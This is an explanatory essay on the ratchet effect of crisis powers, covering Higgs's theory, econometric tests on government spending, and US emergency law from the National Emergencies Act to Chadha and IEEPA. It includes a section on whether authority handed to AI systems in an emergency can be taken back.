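# The ratchet effect of emergency powers, and whether authority given to AI in a crisis would be taken back

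## What is the ratchet effect, and what would count as giving emergency powers back?

The ratchet effect is the tendency of authority or spending gained in a crisis to fall back only partly when the crisis ends. The name comes from a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn only one way. In wars, depressions, terrorist attacks and pandemics, governments spend more, set up agencies and take powers that they would not have in ordinary times. They give some of this up when the danger passes, but in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, the economic historian Robert Higgs (2009) argues that they do not give up enough, so each emergency leaves government bigger or stronger than it would otherwise have been. Governments can now also hand decisions to AI systems in a crisis, when people are too slow or too few, and they might not fully take that authority back afterwards.

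An emergency delegation is authority that an official, body, firm or automated system receives because of a crisis and would not otherwise hold. It often rests on a state of emergency, a formal declaration that allows the use of exceptional legal powers. About nine in ten national constitutions provide for one. A declaration usually shifts power from the legislature and the courts to the executive and narrows civil and political rights. An emergency delegation can also happen without a declaration, such as when a ministry hires a contractor in a panic to run its vaccine bookings. Rollback is the return of delegated authority to whoever held it before, in law and in practice.

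### Why crises move authority

Speed and secrecy are the old arguments for giving power to an executive. In *Federalist 70* (1788), Hamilton defended the proposed US Constitution's single president by arguing that "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" come more easily to one person than to a group, and become harder as the group grows. An assembly of several hundred cannot answer an attack overnight or keep a negotiation quiet. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, the legal scholars Posner and Vermeule (2003) describe a modern version of the argument, in which emergency power should shift from the American states to the federal government, and from Congress and the courts to the executive. They assume that judges defer to the executive in wartime because they believe deference lets it act quickly.

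Public support also helps emergency powers expand. Higgs argues that in ordinary times nearly every substantial proposal has organised opponents, who are usually strong enough to block it or water it down. A crisis weakens them. Frightened people demand that officials do something, mostly without any definite idea of what, and leave the choice to the officials. People therefore tend to hand over authority when they are least inclined to scrutinise it. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, adds that a crisis frees an American president from any formal duty to build political support for a measure beforehand.

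Legislators aren't necessarily wrong to give the executive more authority in an emergency. Vermeule (2008) grants that executives usually gain authority in emergencies and asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. Keeping the new arrangement afterward isn't necessarily wrong either. Most people expect the authority to go back because speed and secrecy matter less once the danger is over, but a crisis can also show that the old arrangement was bad. After a banking collapse, few people want the old banking rules restored, since those rules may have helped to cause it. When a power outlasts its emergency, we need to explain why, and sometimes the reason is that people considered it calmly and decided to keep it.

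### Four things that can stay behind

Whether a government has given its emergency powers back depends largely on what one counts. Spending, legal authority, the use of that authority, and the organisations and skills that grew up around it can each persist after a crisis, even if the others decline.

Economists have mostly measured the ratchet effect by government spending, which is the easiest part to count. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs complains that they took his hypothesis to be only about government budgets. Budgets can be a poor guide to authority. In *Government Growth*, Higgs separates a government's size from its scope (how many matters it tries to influence) and its power (its capacity to coerce effectively). His example is the Social Security Act, which widened the federal government's scope and power in 1935, during the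 Great Depression, but took two more decades to have a major effect on federal spending.

Legal authority can remain on the books without burdening anyone. *Manufactured Emergencies* cites a count of more than 136 American statutes that allow a president to assert an emergency. Officials can use such authority more or less often without any change to the text of the law. Higgs notes that regulators can gut a rule by failing to enforce it, and that their successors can crack down on violations that had been ignored. Disuse is therefore a weaker kind of rollback than repeal, because officials can start using the power again without a vote.

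Organisations created in a crisis can also outlast it. President Nixon created the Federal Energy Office to deal with the energy crisis of 1973. It was put on a statutory basis as the Federal Energy Administration in 1974, and by 1977 it had become the Department of Energy. A crisis can have lasting effects through the people who worked on it, too. Higgs quotes Godfrey Hodgson's biography of Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war from 1940 to 1945, on the lawyers and academics who served in wartime Washington and went home with contacts, attitudes and beliefs acquired there. Many of them shaped American defence policy for decades. Spending figures would not show this influence, and it is hard to see how any law could have reversed it.

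France and Israel show how much the choice of measure matters. Johnson recounts in *Permanent Emergency* that France declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of 2015 and let it expire in 2017, but that just before it expired, Parliament wrote several of the powers into permanent law, including restrictions on movement without a warrant and the forced closure of religious establishments. Israel has kept a state of emergency in force since 1948 by renewing it regularly. If we count only declarations, France went back to normal and Israel did not, but the contrast is much less sharp if we compare their laws.

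A demanding but workable standard for rollback is that the exceptional authority has lapsed, no ordinary statute reproduces it, and whoever made the decisions before the emergency is making them again in practice. Leftover spending need not count against rollback, because a government can pay war pensions for fifty years without keeping any wartime power. A surviving office need not count against it either, if the office only plans for the next epidemic and can't give anyone orders.

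### The baseline problem

Governments also grow for reasons unrelated to crises, as populations age and new technologies bring new things to regulate. What remains after a crisis therefore has to be compared with what would have existed without it, but not all definitions of the ratchet require this. *Ratchet effect*, an encyclopedia entry by Coyne, Hall and Owens (2025), compares government after the crisis with its size before. Higgs describes an episode that runs from normality through expansion, maturity and retrenchment to a new normality. His test is whether retrenchment brings government back to the level it would have reached had it kept growing at its earlier pace.

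Suppose an index of executive authority stands at 10 before a crisis, peaks at 40 and settles at 18 afterwards. The index rose by 30 points (40 − 10) and 8 of them remain (18 − 10), so the naive retained share is 8/30, or 27%. But if authority was already rising and would have reached 15 by the same date without the crisis, the crisis accounts for only 3 of the remaining points (18 − 15), and the retained share net of trend is 3/30, or 10%.

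Everything hangs on the 15, as the table shows by keeping 10, 40 and 18 fixed and changing only the trend.

| Level that trend growth alone would have reached | Points left over from the crisis | Share of the 30-point surge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (no growth) | 8 | 27% |
| 15 | 3 | 10% |
| 18 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | −2 | −7% |

In the bottom row the crisis has left the executive with less authority than it would otherwise have had, though the naive figure is still 27%. (A purist would subtract trend growth from the peak as well. If the trend had reached 12 by then, the surge shrinks to 28 points and the 10% becomes 11%, which hardly matters.)

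Nobody can observe the 15, the level authority would have reached without the crisis. It can be estimated by extending the old trend line, as Higgs does, or by looking at similar countries that had no crisis, but either estimate will be disputed. Posner and Vermeule think that the long rise of executive power owes more to technological and demographic change than to a string of emergencies. If so, studies that ignore the trend will mistake ordinary growth for a ratchet. Higgs replies, in effect, that crises also contribute to the trend, because each one alters the conditions from which later growth starts. Suppose that 3 of the 5 points of "normal" growth in the example are the after-effect of an earlier war. Then 10% is still the right figure for the latest crisis, but it understates the total effect of crises. Without either crisis, authority would stand at 12, so 6 of today's 18 points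 come from emergencies.

Comparing against the baseline also shows that there can be no ratchet effect even when no powers are given back. In the row where the trend alone would have reached 18, there is no ratchet effect because the crisis made no lasting difference. It only brought forward a transfer of authority that was coming anyway. But nobody gave the 8 points back. That won't matter to someone who only wants to know what crises cause, but it probably should matter to someone who cares about who holds power and whether anyone ever properly agreed to it.

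### What it means to delegate to an AI system

Scales of automation can help describe how much a health ministry delegates when it uses an AI system to share out scarce ventilators among hospitals in an epidemic. Engineers have used such scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, meaning systems that take actions as well as answer questions, and names each level after the role left to the user.

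As operators, the ministry's officials draw up the ventilator allocation and ask the system for a forecast when they want one. As collaborators, they split the work with it and can take over any part. As consultants, they give it their views while it plans and acts. As approvers, they hear from it only when it gets stuck or an action needs a signature. As observers, they read the logs while the system moves the ventilators, and their only control is an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the system is, since a developer can require a very able system to ask before every step. That is mildly encouraging for rollback, because a ministry that raised the level in March could, on paper, lower it in September.

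The setting on paper may not show who is deciding, however. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, control over the decision in practice. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn the payoffs of the available projects. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior learns the payoffs, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate learns them, she does best to approve his suggestion, provided their interests overlap to some degree, because she might choose something worse on her own. The subordinate therefore effectively decides with probability (1 − E) × e.

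Suppose, using invented figures, that the subordinate is informed 90% of the time and the superior 80%. The subordinate's proposal then decides in 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, of cases. If an emergency cuts the superior's figure to 10%, the subordinate's proposal decides in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, even though no one has formally transferred any authority. Aghion and Tirole list urgency and overload among the things that shift real authority downwards, and an emergency brings a lot of both. Their model is about people in firms, but this step doesn't depend on the subordinate being a person. It applies fairly well to an AI system that reads every hospital's figures each minute and reports to a busy official.

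Advice that officials always follow belongs at the least visible end of the scale of delegation, with power to act without approval at the other. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes such a system as acquiring informal authority, which comes from users' belief that it is more competent than they are, whether or not it is. But a perfect record of agreement does not prove that officials have handed over authority. An official who checked a hundred recommendations and found them all sound will have the same record as one who clicked "approve" a hundred times without checking. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sensibly treats human approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and really override the recommendation.

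The right to withdraw a delegation can also be nominal or practical. A contract that lets the ministry cancel on thirty days' notice gives it a nominal right, but the ministry can use that right only if its officials can tell when to cancel and somebody else can allocate ventilators on the thirty-first day. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly notes that a robot's stop button protects very little when the operator lacks the information, training, physical access or time to use it. Legal delegations have a similar gap, since the US Congress can grant a president power by a simple majority but needs two-thirds of both houses to take it back if the president vetoes the repeal.

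None of this makes delegation to a machine inherently irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are mostly concerned with far worse outcomes, but they accept that people may delegate a great deal and still keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Legislatures have also long delegated power to government agencies with more expertise than they have. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares AI systems with these agencies, which may drift from their original goals but which administrative law tries to control.

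One difference is that an AI system usually comes from a supplier, who may keep some control over it. Hamilton argued for a single executive partly because the public can see whom to blame, and so whom to remove. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* warns that AI can hide who has control, with providers keeping more influence than they admit while the human operators take the blame for failures. A ministry may therefore have to find out who holds its authority before it can take it back.

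The baseline problem will also be worse for AI, because hospitals and ministries are adopting it quickly even outside crises. If the ministry would have bought the same system two years later without an epidemic, its continued use five years on is not a ratchet effect, even if no official has allocated a ventilator since.

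## Did governments stay larger after wars and depressions?

Government spending in Britain and Sweden took a larger share of national income after the First World War than before it, and American federal spending stayed higher after both that war and the Great Depression. But economists who have looked for a general ratchet effect over longer periods and in more countries have mostly not found one. Nearly all of them measured spending, whereas Higgs, who gave the thesis its best-known form, cares more about authority. The thesis could therefore hold for legal powers even if it fails for budgets.

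### How Higgs's ratchet works

*Crisis and Leviathan* (Higgs, 2012), first published in 1987, follows American government from the depression of the 1890s to the 1980s. Higgs (1985) had already described five stages of government growth in *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change*. They lead from normality, through a surge and a partial retreat, to a new normality in which ordinary growth resumes from a higher starting point.

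The last stage is critical because the gap can still close. Suppose a government comes out of a war 10% larger than it would otherwise have been. If it goes back to growing at its old rate, it stays 10% larger permanently. If it grows half a percentage point a year more slowly than that, the gap closes in about 19 years. A government that is still larger than it would otherwise have been five years after a war ends is therefore weak evidence of a ratchet.

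Higgs's explanation of why governments take control of more of the economy in a big war, which most people take for granted, is probably the most original part of the theory. A government at war could in principle raise taxes, pay soldiers enough to make them volunteer, and outbid civilian buyers for steel. It would be spending far more, but on a job it already had. But taxpayers could then see the cost of the war in their tax bills, and support for a war falls as its visible cost rises. A government that conscripts soldiers, caps prices and allots raw materials by official priority can get the same resources while shifting much of the cost to conscripts and to firms that can't get steel, and nobody adds up that cost. Higgs concludes that officials take command of more decisions in a crisis largely because this hides costs that would be visible if the government bought what it needed. He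 grants that concealment may not be the only reason, since in a large enough war taxes might not be able to raise enough to pay everyone a price they would accept.

Higgs explains why government doesn't fully retreat after a crisis by looking at how people's beliefs change. Agencies and their clients resist cuts, but in his view this can't account for changes in what judges allow and voters tolerate. People who have lived under wartime controls notice that elections still take place and churches are still open, so warnings about where the controls will lead start to sound exaggerated. Administrators get better at running the controls, and some people build careers on them. Higgs compares this to firms that use a lot of machinery, which learn mainly how to improve machinery and so have a reason to use more of it. Similarly, a society that has run a command economy learns how to run one and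 stops learning how to make markets work better.

Legal precedents are easier to trace than beliefs, and several set in 1917 and 1918 were used again in the 1930s. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 gave the president power over dealings in gold and foreign exchange. Franklin Roosevelt relied on it in March 1933 to close the banks, the first of several steps that took the United States off the gold standard. Also in 1917, the Supreme Court upheld by five votes to four a law that raised railway wages to avert a strike. In 1934 it drew on that decision to uphold Minnesota's emergency moratorium on mortgage foreclosures. The War Labor Board of 1918 backed workers' right to organise and bargain collectively. Congress wrote nearly the same provisions into the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, and then into the National Labor Relations Act after the Court struck down the first law in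 1935.

These chains show that lawyers and legislators reused wartime tools, but not that the war changed anyone's mind about gold or unions. Higgs offers the change of mind as a hypothesis for historians to check in private papers and congressional hearings.

Higgs uses the 1890s as his example of a crisis that didn't enlarge government. Unemployment reached 18%, and jobless men marched on Washington to demand relief. President Grover Cleveland refused it, kept the gold standard and resisted an income tax. Higgs credits the classical liberalism of Cleveland and his allies, and concludes that a crisis enlarges government only when the prevailing ideology allows it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any outcome fits if we infer the ideology from whether government grew. A test needs separate evidence about ideology. Higgs concedes that statistical work tends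 to treat ideology as a residual, meaning whatever measured self-interest doesn't explain, and he proposes to infer it instead from the rhetoric and values of opinion leaders.

Even Higgs, the leading advocate of the ratchet, describes a large rollback of wartime authority after the Second World War. The federal government quickly dismantled much of the apparatus that had controlled nearly all wages and prices. Higgs lists what remained, including government-financed factories, an income tax that raised far more revenue, the GI Bill's benefits for veterans, and a new conscription law in 1948. Elsewhere he notes that New York City's rent controls also date from that war. His argument concerns how much the remainder matters.

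### The tax version and the recession version

Peacock and Wiseman proposed a simpler mechanism in 1961, after studying British public spending. They saw a series of plateaus separated by wartime peaks. *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure* (Durevall and Henrekson, 2010) summarises their explanation, known as the displacement effect. Governments in peacetime would like to spend more than taxpayers will stand for. A crisis such as a war makes people accept taxes they would previously have refused, and they go on tolerating them afterwards. The government can then pay for programmes it had wanted all along, so spending settles on a higher plateau.

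Richard Bird argued in the early 1970s that ordinary recessions are enough to raise the government's share of national income permanently. Suppose a country has an income of 100 and its government spends 30. If income falls to 95 and spending plans don't change, the government's share rises from 30% to 31.6% without anyone deciding to raise it. If spending then grows in step with income during the recovery, the higher share becomes permanent. In 1978, Buchanan and Wagner gave a more political explanation for the same pattern. They argued that politicians run deficits in a slump, as Keynesian economics recommends, but don't run matching surpluses in a boom, because voters notice spending more readily than the cost of borrowing.

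Durevall and Henrekson treat all of these as variants of one hypothesis, since each predicts that the government's share of the economy will rise in bad times and not come back down. That is reasonable for a test on spending data, but the variants differ in which crises count. Peacock and Wiseman's version requires rare, large upheavals such as wars, while Bird's ratchet should operate in recessions, every few years. Evidence against a ratchet in recessions may therefore not rule out one after wars.

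### What the tests found

Durevall and Henrekson have some of the longest data, covering Sweden from 1800 to 2006 and Britain from 1830 to 2006. They compare the ratchet with its main rival, Wagner's Law, the nineteenth-century economist Adolph Wagner's claim that government's share of the economy rises as people get richer. They first check whether the spending share and income per head are cointegrated, meaning that each can drift a long way over time but the two keep returning to the same relationship. If spending returns to a path set by income, then increases left over from past crises can't be the only reason it grows.

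The relationship between income and the government spending share was inconsistent. Before the 1860s the share fell as incomes grew. It rose with income from then until 1914 and again from 1920 to the early 1970s, though the Swedish evidence for the first of these periods is weak. After that the link disappears unless the analysis also accounts for the proportion of children and old people in the population. With that adjustment, it is stable from 1920 to 2006. These results are a problem for Wagner's claim that the share rises with income, and for the claim that the ratchet explains most of the growth.

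For the ratchet itself, Durevall and Henrekson test whether spending responds differently to good and bad times. They estimate a trend for income per head and measure how far each year lies above or below it. Call the response of the spending share to a year above trend b<sub>P</sub>, and its response to a year below trend b<sub>N</sub>. If the share falls in booms and rises in slumps, both numbers are negative. The ratchet effect requires that

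b<sub>P</sub> > b<sub>N</sub>,

which means that the share falls less in a boom than it rises in an equally large slump. Suppose, with invented figures, that b<sub>P</sub> is −0.5 and b<sub>N</sub> is −1.5. A year in which income is 2% above trend lowers the spending share by 1% of its level, and a year 2% below trend raises it by 3%. The two together leave the share about 2% higher, and if nothing pulls it back, repeated cycles will keep pushing it up.

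The table gives the estimated difference, b<sub>P</sub> − b<sub>N</sub>, after allowing for delayed responses. A ratchet would make it positive.

| Period | Sweden | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1914 | No significant difference | Large, but not statistically significant |
| Between the wars | 1.78, not statistically significant | Statistically significant |
| After the Second World War | Close to zero | 2.74, significant at the 10% level |

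Post-war Britain looks like the strongest evidence for a ratchet. The asymmetry between good and bad years added nearly 10 percentage points to the spending share between 1948 and 1984, about 70% of the share's total growth. But it arose because spending rose fast in good years, whereas in Bird's theory the ratchet operates in bad ones. The interwar results fit his theory better but are based on very few years. Durevall and Henrekson conclude that there was some asymmetry in Britain but that the ratchet is not a general cause of government growth.

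That conclusion is fair for recessions, but the estimates are much weaker evidence about wars, because they leave out the First World War and adjust for the extreme years of the Second. The study's direct evidence on wars comes from inspecting graphs by eye, for two wars in Britain and Sweden. The graphs plot the spending share against its previous peak. Spending did not return to its pre-war level in either country after 1918. After 1945, the British graph shows displacement only if one ignores the trend already under way, and rapid growth in the 1950s and 1960s obscures any displacement in Sweden. The Swedish share also peaked during the economic crises around 1982 and 1993, but it fell after both.

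Earlier results also conflict. In 1977, Diamond found no support for displacement, using a simpler model with no delayed responses. Goff did find support in *Persistence in Government Spending Fluctuations* (1998), which used American data for 1889–1995 to study how long a temporary shock to spending lasts. In the simplest model of persistence, this year's spending equals a constant plus a fraction of last year's spending plus a new shock. If the fraction is 0.8, about 1% of a shock remains after 20 years (0.8<sup>20</sup>), compared with 67% if it is 0.98. Goff found strong persistence, particularly after 1930.

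But spending can persist without a ratchet. In Goff's kind of model, a cut lasts as long as an increase, so spending climbs only if the upward shocks are larger or more frequent. Durevall and Henrekson object that he never tested whether they were. They add that spending may look persistent simply because something he left out, such as population, changes slowly. So the American data are consistent with a ratchet, but also with a government that finds it hard to change course in either direction.

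Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined American federal spending from 1800 onwards. Spending appears to ratchet upwards with the Civil War, both world wars and the Depression. After he excluded war-related spending and adjusted for the tendency of each year's figure to resemble the last, only the ratchets at the First World War and the Depression were still clear. Both fall close to a lasting acceleration in federal growth early in the twentieth century, so he doubted the ratchet theory and asked what had caused the acceleration. Holcombe (1997), in *Federal Government Growth Before the New Deal*, dates its start to the Progressive Era, before the United States entered the First World War. Higgs also thinks elite opinion turned towards activist government in that era, so the two disagree less about the chronology than about whether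 the crises added much to federal growth.

More recently, Gallegati and Tamberi (2022), in *Long swings in the growth of government expenditure*, examined 17 developed countries from 1880 to 2018 and found three long waves of growth in public spending. The first two match the arms build-ups and wars of the first half of the twentieth century, as a ratchet would predict, though the figures for some war years in several countries are approximations. The third peaked around 1970, after a generation of peace, so the ratchet can't explain it. Gallegati and Tamberi suggest that ideology can, because governments expanded while people worried mainly about market failures and their growth slowed when people began to worry about government failures. Higgs also gives ideology a role, but in this case it changed without a crisis and eventually slowed the growth of government.

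Economic crises since the 1960s provide little support for a ratchet. Young and Bologna (2016), in *Crises and Government*, followed 70 countries from 1966 to 2010 and measured the size and scope of government five and ten years after each crisis. Most of the effects were statistically insignificant, and inflation and currency crises tended to reduce regulation. *And yet it grows*, a study of 69 countries, reports some evidence of ratchets, and larger increases in spending and regulation after a growth crisis when the left was in power. The effect of an economic crisis seems to depend a good deal on who is governing and on the type of crisis.

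### The Swedish objection

Sweden fought in neither world war and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet it built one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. The economist Tyler Cowen cited this as evidence against the view that war explains the growth of government. He added that many Western governments were already growing before 1914, and that they grew a great deal in the 1970s, after a prosperous and fairly calm decade.

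Bryan Caplan, another economist, wrote at Econlib (2014) that he had rejected Higgs's theory because of the Swedish case until he saw the figures in Tullock's encyclopedia entry *Government Spending*. Sweden stayed out of the fighting in the Second World War but still faced a crisis, and government's share of its national product rose by 25 percentage points, compared with 35 in the United States. Cowen answered that the figures count against Higgs, because Swedish spending returned to its long-run trend after the war. Caplan replied that the trend had steepened in the 1930s and that spending fell only part of the way back after the war. Higgs also joined in, mostly to complain that the discussion had little to do with his claims.

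Cowen seems to have the stronger argument on spending. According to Durevall and Henrekson, government spending was a markedly larger share of national income in Britain, which fought in both world wars, than in Sweden until the mid-1950s. Sweden then overtook Britain in peacetime, and by 1980 its share was 60%, compared with Britain's 43%. Higgs has contrasted Sweden with Switzerland to argue that modern economies don't inevitably produce big governments. But Switzerland, like Sweden, stayed out of both wars, so this comparison doesn't support a theory that relies on war either.

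None of this refutes Higgs's thesis. He never denied that governments grow for other reasons. At the Independent Institute, he presents the ratchet as a claim about the United States since the Progressive Era, and mocks economists who reject it for not being a law that fits every country and period. That defence is legitimate, but if the ratchet depends on local ideology and is only one of several causes of government growth, the American record is of little use for predicting what another country will do after its next crisis.

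### Is "more government" well defined?

Warren Samuels, an economist who worked on the relationship between law and markets, made a more basic criticism of *Crisis and Leviathan*. He thought that Higgs's own ideology drove the explanation, that Higgs had misunderstood how far economic command and control extends, and that he had neglected rival explanations. Markets also depend on state power, since a court that enforces a debt or evicts a tenant is coercing someone. A moratorium on foreclosures changes whom the state will coerce, but it doesn't obviously make government larger.

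This is a good reason to distrust any single measure of "bigger government", but it matters less for the narrower question of rollback. When the War Production Board allotted aluminium among factories, officials made a decision that buyers and sellers had made before. We can ask whether buyers and sellers got that decision back without first settling how much government there was on either date.

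The ratchet model still has supporters. *The Independent Review*, where Higgs has been editor at large, published a symposium on it in 2025. Coyne and Hall extend the model to overlapping crises, and use it to explain how the United States built its nuclear arsenal against Nazi Germany and then the Soviet Union, and why it began to shrink that arsenal in the mid-1960s. Yonk and Stamm argue that the United States and China each treat the other's expansion as a crisis, which leaves little time for either to scale back. Denkyirah and March apply the model to the American Covid-19 vaccine programme. Novak (2025), in *Endogenous Ratcheting*, disputes that recent decades have been an age of austerity, and describes how people who gain from crisis measures combine their interests with moral arguments for keeping them. Most contributors start from Higgs's model and apply it to new cases, so the symposium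 is better evidence that the model can be used in many settings than that it is correct.

### What spending data leave out

In *Crisis and Leviathan*, Higgs writes that "Authority comes first: no authority, then no taxing, spending, or employment." If so, a new power will affect spending late, and sometimes not at all. Social Security took two decades to become a large federal expense, so a study that stops ten years after a crisis, as Young and Bologna's main estimates do, would have missed most of its cost. In a statistical model that links each year's spending to that year's events, the growth would appear to come from the 1950s and 1960s, although Congress created the programme in the Depression.

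Price controls and rationing cost a treasury little for the number of decisions they transfer to the government. The 1917 power over gold dealings would barely have shown in the accounts of the 1920s, but Roosevelt could still use it in 1933. Gallegati and Tamberi acknowledge that studies of spending usually leave out regulation because it is hard to measure. They think long-run growth in regulation would probably show up in the cost of the officials who enforce it. That may be true of regulation that needs a large inspectorate, but not of a power that a president can use by proclamation.

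Spending can even move in the opposite direction from authority. Higgs gives the example of a town that closes its sewage plant and orders every household and business to treat its own waste. The town's budget shrinks while its control over residents grows. He also points to the end of the American draft in 1973. The government gave up the power to force men into the army, which it had used in both world wars. It then had to offer higher pay to attract volunteers, so government grew as measured by spending.

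## Why does the US Congress so rarely end a national emergency?

Legal authority is harder to measure than spending, but American national emergencies leave an unusually clear record, because each one starts with a dated declaration that the president has to renew every year. The Brennan Center, a New York legal institute, lists 91 declarations since 1979 in its table *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, updated in June 2026. Congress has ended only one of them, the Covid-19 emergency, about a month before President Biden planned to end it. Congress mostly hasn't tried, because most of these emergencies support foreign sanctions that few members oppose. But when both houses voted twice in 2019 to end one of President Trump's emergencies, he vetoed both resolutions.

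### Four forgotten emergencies

In 1970, President Nixon paid for military action in Cambodia under the emergency provisions of a Civil War law. *Congress Has More Power Than It Thinks* (Dreeben, Sanchez and O'Brien-Powers, 2026) recounts that the Senate responded by cataloguing all the emergency powers that Congress had given to presidents and never taken back. A special Senate committee reported in 1973 that four national emergencies were still in force. Roosevelt had declared one over the bank failures of 1933, Truman one over the Korean War in 1950, and Nixon two, over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971. Together they kept about 470 provisions of federal law available to the president. The postal strike had lasted about a week, but the emergency declared over it had no end date, and no law required anyone to decide whether to keep it.

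Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, by 388 votes to 5 in the House and by a voice vote in the Senate. The Act cancelled most of the powers that rested on the four old emergencies, after a two-year delay, and set rules for new ones. A president must declare an emergency publicly and name the statutes he means to use. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. Each house must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it, but Congress ignored this duty for decades. The Act originally also let Congress end an emergency at any time by a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president.

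A year later, Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which took over the peacetime role of the Trading with the Enemy Act that Roosevelt had used in 1933. Once a president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, IEEPA lets him freeze foreign-owned property and block transactions. Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto!!* (2026) points out that IEEPA's original text also let Congress stop him without his consent.

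### How the Supreme Court raised the threshold

A legislative veto is a provision that lets Congress cancel an executive decision without the president's signature. The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*. Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had stayed in the United States after his visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, using a power that Congress had delegated to the attorney general. The law that delegated this power also allowed either house to cancel a suspension by majority vote, and in 1975 the House of Representatives cancelled Chadha's.

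The Court reasoned that the House had changed Chadha's legal rights, since he could stay in the country before the vote but not after it. Changing the rights of people outside Congress is legislating, and the Constitution lets Congress legislate only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president to sign or veto. The House had acted without the Senate or the president, so its vote had no legal force.

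The National Emergencies Act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which required both houses but bypassed the president, so the same reasoning ruled it out. In 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which goes to the president like any bill. If he vetoes it, two-thirds of each house must vote to override him.

The Court struck down the veto but left the attorney general's power standing, though it could have decided that the two fell together. Diedrich (2026), a practising lawyer, calls the surviving delegation "supercharged" in the essay *Delegation Running Ratchet*, because the official kept the authority and Congress lost its check. The same thing happened to other statutes. Glassman, in *SCOTUS, tariffs, IEEPA, and the legislative veto*, argues that Congress never enacted IEEPA in its present form, since the version it voted for let simple majorities cancel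 individual uses of the power. That seems right. Congress could in principle have narrowed IEEPA after 1983, but only with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### The retrieval problem

In November 2025 the Supreme Court heard a challenge to President Trump's tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The government's lawyer argued that Congress could always amend the statute if it disliked the president's actions. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied that Congress faced a "serious retrieval problem". A bare majority in Congress can delegate a power, because presidents are happy to sign laws that give them more authority. Taking the power back is much harder, because the president who holds it will probably veto the attempt. He described the result as a one-way ratchet that gradually moves power to the executive. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised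 the same concern, which the legal scholar Vikram Amar had set out in 1996.

If every member votes, 218 of the 435 representatives and 51 of the 100 senators can delegate a power to the president. Taking it back over a veto requires 290 representatives and 67 senators, so 146 representatives or 34 senators can let the president keep it, even if everyone else in Congress wants it back.

The gap is smaller in practice in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. A resolution to end an emergency is entitled to a vote and needs only a simple majority to pass. Delegating new power therefore usually takes 60 senators, while taking it back over a veto takes 67. The House has no filibuster, so the gap there is the full 72 votes.

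Gorsuch wanted judges to take this into account when a statute is unclear. If a court reads a power too narrowly, the president can ask Congress to grant it by ordinary majorities, but if the court reads it too broadly, Congress may need two-thirds of both houses to correct the mistake. Amar and Mazzone (2026) find this argument convincing in *The Future of the "Major Questions Doctrine" and Executive Power*, and Amar had made it to the Court in a brief. Barrett was more cautious in her written opinion than she had been at the hearing. She asked why judges should interfere if the Constitution allows Congress to give the president a particular power.

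Diedrich adds that the problem is worse for some delegations than others. The table lists them from hardest to easiest to take back, though he does not rank the middle four against each other.

| Who holds the power | What helps Congress take it back | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The president, or an official he can dismiss at will | Nothing | IEEPA |
| An independent agency whose members have fixed terms | The president has less reason to veto, because he doesn't control the agency | The federal mine safety commission |
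| The executive, subject to a legislative veto | A majority could block each use, until *Chadha* | Suspension of deportations |
| The president, for a fixed period | The power ends unless Congress extends it | Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 |
| The executive, if it needs new money each year | Congress can refuse the money | Programmes that depend on annual funding |
| Courts, states, private parties or Congress's own agencies | The holder of the power has no veto | The Congressional Budget Office |

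Even in the bottom row, a law taking the power back needs the president's signature or a supermajority, but the president has less reason to refuse to sign when the authority at stake isn't his own. The options in the middle of the table are also narrowing. The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *Chadha*, and when Diedrich wrote, it seemed ready to let presidents dismiss the members of most independent agencies.

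The National Emergencies Act of 1976 also has a time limit, but Diedrich doesn't count it as one, and he is probably right. The president can continue an emergency under the Act just by publishing a notice once a year, whereas the power under Section 122 ends unless Congress extends it.

### Can Congress get power back in other ways?

Some lawyers think Congress's difficulty in taking back power is exaggerated. Diedrich cites the law professor Josh Blackman, who played it down in a blog post the day after the hearing. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented in the tariff case, denied that Congress needed two-thirds majorities to restrain the president, and pointed to its control over spending and appointments and its power of oversight.

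Dreeben and his co-authors make the fullest case for this view. In 2011 Congress attached limits on moving detainees out of Guantánamo Bay to a spending bill. President Obama objected to them but signed the bill because a veto would have left the government without funding. In the 1980s Congress barred the Reagan administration from spending its funds on military aid to the contras in Nicaragua. Dreeben and his co-authors also argue that a president may give way without being outvoted, because it is politically dangerous to ignore opposition strong enough to get a resolution through Congress.

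These constraints work best against policies that cost money. A tariff brings money in, and freezing a foreign official's bank account costs very little. Diedrich makes this point about powers that raise revenue, and it also applies to much of what a president can do under IEEPA. Amar and Mazzone add that a president can do a lot of damage before the next spending bill comes up.

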